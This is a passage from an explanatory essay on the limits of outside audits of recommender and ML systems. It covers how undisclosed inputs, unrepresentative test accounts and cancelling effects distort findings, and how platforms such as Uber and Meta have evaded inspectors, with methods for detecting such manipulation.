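Krafft and colleagues want the law to let accredited researchers create large numbers of automated accounts, as long as the accounts don't manipulate other users. They also ask for better data interfaces, for a way for users to share only part of their feeds, and for legal protection for automated audits. Data access under the DSA may now answer the question about RNF, since a vetted researcher could request records of what its followers saw. It would be harder to find out from such records what would happen if a follower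 clicked on fewer crime stories, because that requires an experiment.

Krafft and colleagues also object to their own proposal, because a platform that knows which accounts belong to auditors could treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars lowered their emissions when they detected a test. Permission would then remove the risk of bans but make the results less trustworthy. To avoid this, researchers could register their accounts with the regulator instead of the platform. The platform could still ban an account that looked automated, but it would have to restore the account if the regulator confirmed that it was part of an approved audit. The platform would then know that the account belonged to auditors, so the researchers would have to analyse any data it collected afterwards separately.

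## What an undisclosed input does to an audit's conclusions

Auditors rarely know every input, even when a platform discloses a lot. How much an unknown input weakens an audit's conclusions depends on how the input behaved during the audit and on how much the auditor claims.

### From an output to its cause

A recommendation has several causes. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists the system's training data, the platform's information about the user, and the algorithm itself. Someone who only watches dog videos will get a feed of dog videos, but that feed doesn't show whether the algorithm narrowed the person's interests or followed them. To find out, an auditor has to learn what the platform would have recommended if some of these causes had been different.

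An auditor who changes one input measures its effect only at the values the undisclosed inputs had during the audit. The auditor can ignore the undisclosed inputs if the effect is the same at all of their values, but if the inputs interact, the result depends on values the auditor doesn't know.

Testing every combination of inputs is impractical. Twenty inputs with two values each give 1,048,576 configurations. If each of the 826 accounts that ran in the AI-agent audit of X had tested a different one, they would have covered fewer than one in a thousand, with no duplicates to measure noise.

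The number of configurations is a problem because inputs can interact. If they didn't, and there were no noise, 21 configurations would be enough for twenty inputs: a baseline and one for each changed input. Lécuyer and colleagues could search 51 emails with 21 accounts because they made a similar assumption, that one email or a small combination triggered each ad. But an outsider can't easily check such an assumption. An undisclosed input also isn't among the twenty, and each one with two values doubles the number of configurations needed to test every combination.

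### Five situations

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a video app shows more dieting videos to accounts with a declared age of 16 than to those with a declared age of 30. The app also responds to the price of the user's phone, but the app's owner has never disclosed this.

If the auditor happens to assign cheap and expensive phones at random, the phones' price adds noise but the comparison stays fair. The auditor needs more accounts, and duplicate accounts on different phones will show how large the noise is, even if nobody knows its source. TikTok's hidden test of a safety feature on its American users would have had the same effect in an audit with random assignment.

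If an audit runs all its 16-year-olds' accounts on cheap phones and all its 30-year-olds' accounts on expensive ones, phone price is confounded with age, and adding more accounts in the same way won't separate their effects. Encryption was a confounder in the 2012 audit of Google Search, because only the real users searched without it.

If every account runs on the same model of phone, the phone's price can't cause a difference between the groups, but the auditor has measured the effect of age on that phone only. This limit is easy to overlook, since a research team naturally sets up all its accounts in the same way. The version of the algorithm can also limit a finding. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

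Auditors mostly need real people's accounts to study the effect of a long history. An auditor who found out about the phones could buy different ones, but nobody can replace ten years of watching, searching and messaging that way. Even the real viewing histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues copied to their YouTube bots were incomplete.

Finally, an input may reveal the auditor. Forty new accounts that all connect from a data centre may look suspicious, and the app could ban them or show them something different. TikTok banned nearly half of the accounts in the 2025 repeat audit. When a platform treats auditors differently, the audit's results may no longer resemble any real user's feed.

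The effect of an undisclosed input depends partly on the audit's design. An IP address, for example, adds noise if the auditor assigns addresses at random, confounds the comparison if each group has its own, and may reveal the audit to the platform if it belongs to a data centre.

### Twenty points for puppets, one for users

Suppose that a declared age of 16 raises the share of dieting videos by 20 percentage points in new accounts and has no effect in old ones, perhaps because the app relies on declared age only until it has seen what a person watches. If 5% of users have new accounts, the average effect across all users is

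(0.05 × 20) + (0.95 × 0) = 1 point

Puppet accounts are nearly always new, so the audit finds 20 points. Using more puppets would make that figure more precise but no closer to 1 point. The figure is correct for new accounts and may matter a great deal to teenagers who have just joined, but it is wrong for 95% of users.

Morosini and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their audit of X. All of their accounts were new, and X may weight profile details differently for established users.

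An auditor who knows only that the effect is 20 percentage points in new accounts, and that 5% of accounts are new, can't work out the average effect across all accounts. New accounts contribute 1 point to that average. Older accounts could contribute anything from −95 to 95 points, because a share of a feed can't rise or fall by more than 100 points. The average effect therefore lies between −94 and 96 points. To narrow that range, the auditor needs evidence or an assumption about older accounts.

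An audit can also miss an effect that most users experience. If the effect appears only after years of use, new sock puppet accounts will not show it.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

Now suppose that a declared age of 16 adds ten points of dieting videos on cheap phones and removes ten on expensive ones. If half of the accounts are on each, the average effect is

(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −10) = 0

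The auditor reports that age makes no difference, although it changes every account's feed by ten points. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident that the effect is zero.

Something like this may have happened in the AI-agent audit of X, most clearly with left-leaning posts. No profile detail had a significant average effect on them, but seven of the 42 estimates for individual personas were significant, while chance alone would produce about two. The researchers could look for this because they had created the personas, whereas auditors can't divide accounts by an input they don't know about.

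The spread of the results may still provide a clue. Suppose dieting videos make up 30% of the feed for every account with a declared age of 30. The accounts with a declared age of 16 would then fall into two clusters, one at 20% and one at 40%. Their average is still 30%, but they vary far more. An auditor who compared the spread as well as the average would notice the difference, unless the phones also affected the older group's feeds in a way that hid it.

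### What random assignment balances

Random assignment balances even inputs that nobody has thought of, but only among the test accounts. If 20 of 40 accounts share some hidden trait, a random split will usually put about ten of them in each group, and a permutation test allows for the occasional uneven split.

Random assignment doesn't make the test accounts resemble other users' accounts. If all 40 are a week old, both groups will contain only week-old accounts. To extend the result to users in general, the auditor needs a representative sample of users or a good reason to think the effect doesn't depend on whatever sets the test accounts apart. Gauthier and colleagues came closer to a representative sample by randomly assigning real users of X, but all of them were paid volunteers in the United States.

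Random assignment also balances only factors that are fixed before the experiment begins. Suppose that accounts that like many videos look automated, and that a platform shows blander videos to suspected bots. Liking videos then does change the test accounts' feeds, but only because it gets them flagged as suspected bots, which would not happen to most people who like videos.

### A simulated platform

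Outsiders can compare an audit's findings with the truth on a simulated platform, but not on a real one. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti simulated a platform similar to Twitter. They trained models to predict likes and retweets, using data from volunteers whose browsers had recorded 16.7 million views of tweets. They then generated 15 days of timelines for 6,363 French accounts. Each account had one timeline ranked by the sum of the predicted chances of a like and a retweet, and another with the newest tweets first.

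In one earlier audit of Twitter, the puppets followed only 55 to 59 accounts each, whereas three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150. Researchers had also chosen session lengths without knowing how long real sessions were. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti varied the number of accounts followed and the session length to see how the results would change. The table gives the median age of the tweets in hours.

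| Simulated audit | Newest first | Ranked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts follow 10 to 100 others | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Accounts follow a realistic number | 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Sessions of 10 tweets | 0.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Sessions of 50 tweets | 1.1 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

The ranking algorithm is the same in every row. An auditor whose puppets followed too few accounts would find little more than half of the difference between the timelines that puppets following a realistic number would show. Most of the change comes from the newest-first timeline, because someone who follows few accounts soon runs out of fresh tweets. These figures and the paper's discussion indicate that following few accounts shrinks the difference between the timelines, although the paper states the opposite in one sentence.

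When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti grouped simulated users by their politics, they found that ranking mostly favoured politicians whom the users already agreed with. Far-left users, for example, saw 42.2% more tweets from communist members of parliament in ranked timelines than in newest-first ones, and 30.8% fewer from the centrist party, though they also saw more from some far-right politicians, who shared their hostility to elites. Averaging over all users hid this more important pattern. Across the whole simulated population, ranking seemed to favour the right, as it had in Twitter's own experiment, with tweets by far-right members appearing 69.6% more often in the ranked timelines.

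The choice of measure could reverse a result. For far-left users, ranking made tweets from the far-left party LFI appear 34.4% more often, but the number of these users who saw at least one such tweet fell by 9.7%.

The simulation can't establish that Twitter's real tilt had the same cause, because it leaves out posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and users' responses don't affect later timelines. These omissions matter less for judging audit methods. If the number of followed accounts can nearly halve a result under a simple, known algorithm, auditors have good reason to worry about its effect under an unknown one.

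### Platforms that prepare for the auditor

These errors can all occur without dishonesty. But some companies have identified inspectors, or predicted what they would look for, and changed what the inspectors found.

Uber used a tool called Greyball to avoid city officials. According to Fortune (2017), the tool identified them from their behaviour in the app and their credit cards, and showed them a fake version of the app with "ghost cars". The Portland Bureau of Transportation found that in December 2014 Uber had tagged 17 riders' accounts in the city, 16 of which belonged to government officials. Fortune reported that Uber denied 29 ride requests from the city's enforcement officers. An officer who tried again from the same account would have got the same false result, so repeating the test would have made that result look more reliable.

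A company can also prepare for an auditor's queries without identifying the auditor. In 2024 Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements, for scams. Reuters reported, in an article republished by Carrier Management (2025), that Meta's staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scam ads, repeated those searches, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Meta later built lists of keywords for other countries "to mimic what regulators may search for", according to an internal document.

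Meta replied that this wasn't misleading, because it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point about the deleted ads, but the searches still aren't a good measure of how many scam ads remain. Suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual searches would find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the regulators see a 100% fall when the total has fallen by 5%. The regulators could have reduced this problem by drawing their search terms at random from a long, secret list.

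### The bouncer problem

Asking a platform to explain each decision can fail to reveal undisclosed inputs. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) shows why by comparing the platform to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but gives some other reason, such as their white shoes. A rejected person can see that their shoes are white but can't tell that the explanation is false.

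Le Merrer and Trédan divide the inputs into those the platform will admit to using (a) and those it wants to hide (h). The platform first makes its real decision about a person, C(a, h). It then invents a second rule, C′, which uses only a and gives the same decision for that person, and explains that rule instead. Such a rule always exists, because each possible yes-or-no rule based on a has an opposite that gives the other answer, so half of them give the required one. A single explanation therefore can't prove that the platform ignored h.

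Comparing several answers can expose the lie. If the bouncer lets in someone else who has white shoes and matches the rejected person in every other disclosed respect, the shoes were not the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair. If the system always gives the same answer to the same question, an incoherent pair proves that something other than the disclosed inputs affected the decision. A recommender's feed doesn't always give the same answer, so an auditor would have to rule out noise first.

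Incoherent pairs may be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained neural networks to judge the credit risk of bank customers, using a dataset of 1,000 people. When they replaced a customer's employment, sex and marital status, age, and status as a foreigner with another customer's, the decision changed in 4.25% of cases. When they replaced only sex and marital status, it changed in 0.27%. They estimated that a user would need to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent one. If the tests were independent, about 107 and 1,704 would be enough, but that is still a lot for one person.

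### Showing the auditor a different system

The bouncer problem concerns false explanations of real decisions, while later work considers platforms that give auditors false decisions. Regulators often audit a platform through a special interface that it provides, so the platform can easily recognise an audit. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies on such an interface alone can't detect a platform that replaces its real system with a fairer one for the audit. Asking more questions doesn't help, because an honest platform with a fair system could have given exactly the same answers.

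Small biases are especially easy to hide. Suppose an auditor submits 400 loan applications, 200 from men and 200 from women, and the gap between their approval rates is one percentage point above the legal limit. Godinot and colleagues show that the platform must change at least

0.01 × 200 = 2

answers to pass. The auditor can plant some applications whose real outcomes are already known and check whether the platform reports them correctly. With n applications, m false answers and k planted cases that the platform can't recognise, the chance of catching it is

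1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

With 50 planted cases, an audit has only a 22% chance of catching a platform that gives two false answers. To hide an excess gap of ten points, the platform would have to change 20 answers, which would raise the chance of catching it to 92%.

Researchers have proposed several defences. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) has the auditor decide in advance which sets of answers would be plausible and treat any other set as suspicious. Godinot and colleagues would make the platform answer a much larger set of questions. The auditor would retrieve only some of the answers, using encryption to hide from the platform which ones. The platform would then have to falsify many more answers to be reasonably sure of passing, which would make the falsification easier to detect. But this defence suits decisions that the platform can make separately, such as whether to approve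 each loan. The posts in a feed depend on what came before them, so an auditor can't simply send a list of questions.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest comparing the audit interface with a second source that the platform doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. The two don't have to match perfectly. In their simulation, a model predicted high incomes for women at only 24% of the rate for men, and the platform gave the auditor altered predictions. The second source contained first names instead of a gender field, and the auditor guessed gender from them with 94.2% accuracy. In 127 checks, an honest platform would therefore produce about seven mismatches, and a much larger number would suggest manipulation. When the auditor used 127 of 750 total queries for these checks, the chance of detecting the manipulation was 70%, and with about 340 checks detection was nearly certain. The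 auditor must estimate the error rate independently, because a platform that supplied a false rate could explain away the mismatches.

Test accounts are also useful for this defence, because a feed collected without the platform's knowledge can serve as the second source. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded the feeds of two puppet accounts during two election periods and looked up the same posts through the interfaces that TikTok and Meta provide for researchers. They concluded that the interfaces fell short of supporting meaningful independent audits.

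A mismatch can come from data lost through error or from two interfaces working differently, so it doesn't prove deceit. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that researchers could not reproduce the behaviour of chatbot apps through the companies' programming interfaces, which don't expose steps such as personalisation and document retrieval.

### Four claims, from safest to weakest

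*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) offers a way to judge how secure an audit's conclusion is. Suppose that after the audit the platform may switch to any other model that would have given the same answers. The audit is manipulation-proof if no such switch could change the property under study by more than a small, agreed amount. The same idea applies to honest platforms, because many algorithms fit the data from any audit. A conclusion is secure if it would be true of all of them.

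The safest claim an audit can make is that the system can produce a particular output. One reliable recording of that output is enough, whatever the inputs were, because any algorithm that fits the data must be able to produce it. If an input is undisclosed, though, the output may be rarer than the audit suggests.

An auditor can fairly safely claim that an input changed the outputs for the audited accounts if the auditor assigned the input at random and the difference is well above the noise. Unknown inputs could explain the difference only if chance split them unevenly between the groups, and the auditor can calculate how likely that is. The auditor may still be wrong about what the input was, since changing an account's name to suggest a different gender can also suggest a different background.

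A claim about how much of a type of content users in general see is much weaker when it rests on sock-puppet accounts. Such a claim requires knowing how common each kind of user is and how the platform treats each kind. Records from a representative group of real users can supply both for the period they cover, so browsing records support stronger conclusions about how much partisan news people saw on Google than any list of queries could.

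An audit's weakest conclusion is that a platform doesn't use an input, because that claim covers every configuration and a single exception disproves it. An audit may find no effect because the input has none, but the effect may also be small, opposite effects may cancel out, the accounts may be too new, or the platform may never have registered the change. For example, one audit found that an account's own clicks didn't raise a site's rank on Google. That couldn't show that Google ignored clicks altogether, and Google did use them.

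An auditor who finds no effect can still report an upper limit on its size. The results from X, for example, make it unlikely that a male name changed the average lift of political posts by more than a few points for accounts like these, though the effect on individual personas could have been larger.

Evidence from inside a company is most valuable for this kind of claim. If a regulator could confirm that a ranking system never receives a user's gender, directly or through another input that reveals it, that would settle the question for every configuration, which no number of test accounts could do.

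### The audits compared

The table gives one important unknown for each case and the best-supported finding that remains.

| Case | Unknown or undisclosed input | Its role in the audit | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, one new account, 2026 | Influence of the phone, city and week | Same throughout | A new account can get a feed full of antisemitic posts within an hour |
| Google Search, 2012 | Possibly where an account had searched before | Never varied within an account | Login and location changed these accounts' results |
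| DuckDuckGo's test of Google, 2018 | Data centre and server tests | Noise that nobody measured | People received different pages for the same query |
| Google job ads, 2014 | Advertisers' bids | Outside the auditor's control | The gender setting changed the ads on one news site in May |
| Conspiracy searches, 2021 | How often people make each search | Unknown to the auditor | Google promoted fewer conspiracy theories than four rivals for the same six queries |
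| YouTube, copied histories, 2021–2023 | Years of viewing, including on phones | Impossible to recreate fully | Automatic choices were more moderate than these viewers' own |
| TikTok, repeat audit, 2025 | Whether TikTok registered likes and follows | Varied with the action under test | Location very probably changes the feed |
| X, AI agents, 2024 | Influence of the account's age | New for every account | These accounts saw more right-leaning posts in the For You feed |
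| Scam ads in Japan, 2024 | Meta's list of expected searches | Anticipated the auditor | The usual searches returned few scam ads |

Noise and confounders are the main problem in only two of these cases. In the others, control accounts and random assignment would not have been enough. If every test account has the same value for an input, someone can discover that the input matters only if they think of varying it, learn about it from the platform, or notice that real users' results differ from those of the test accounts.
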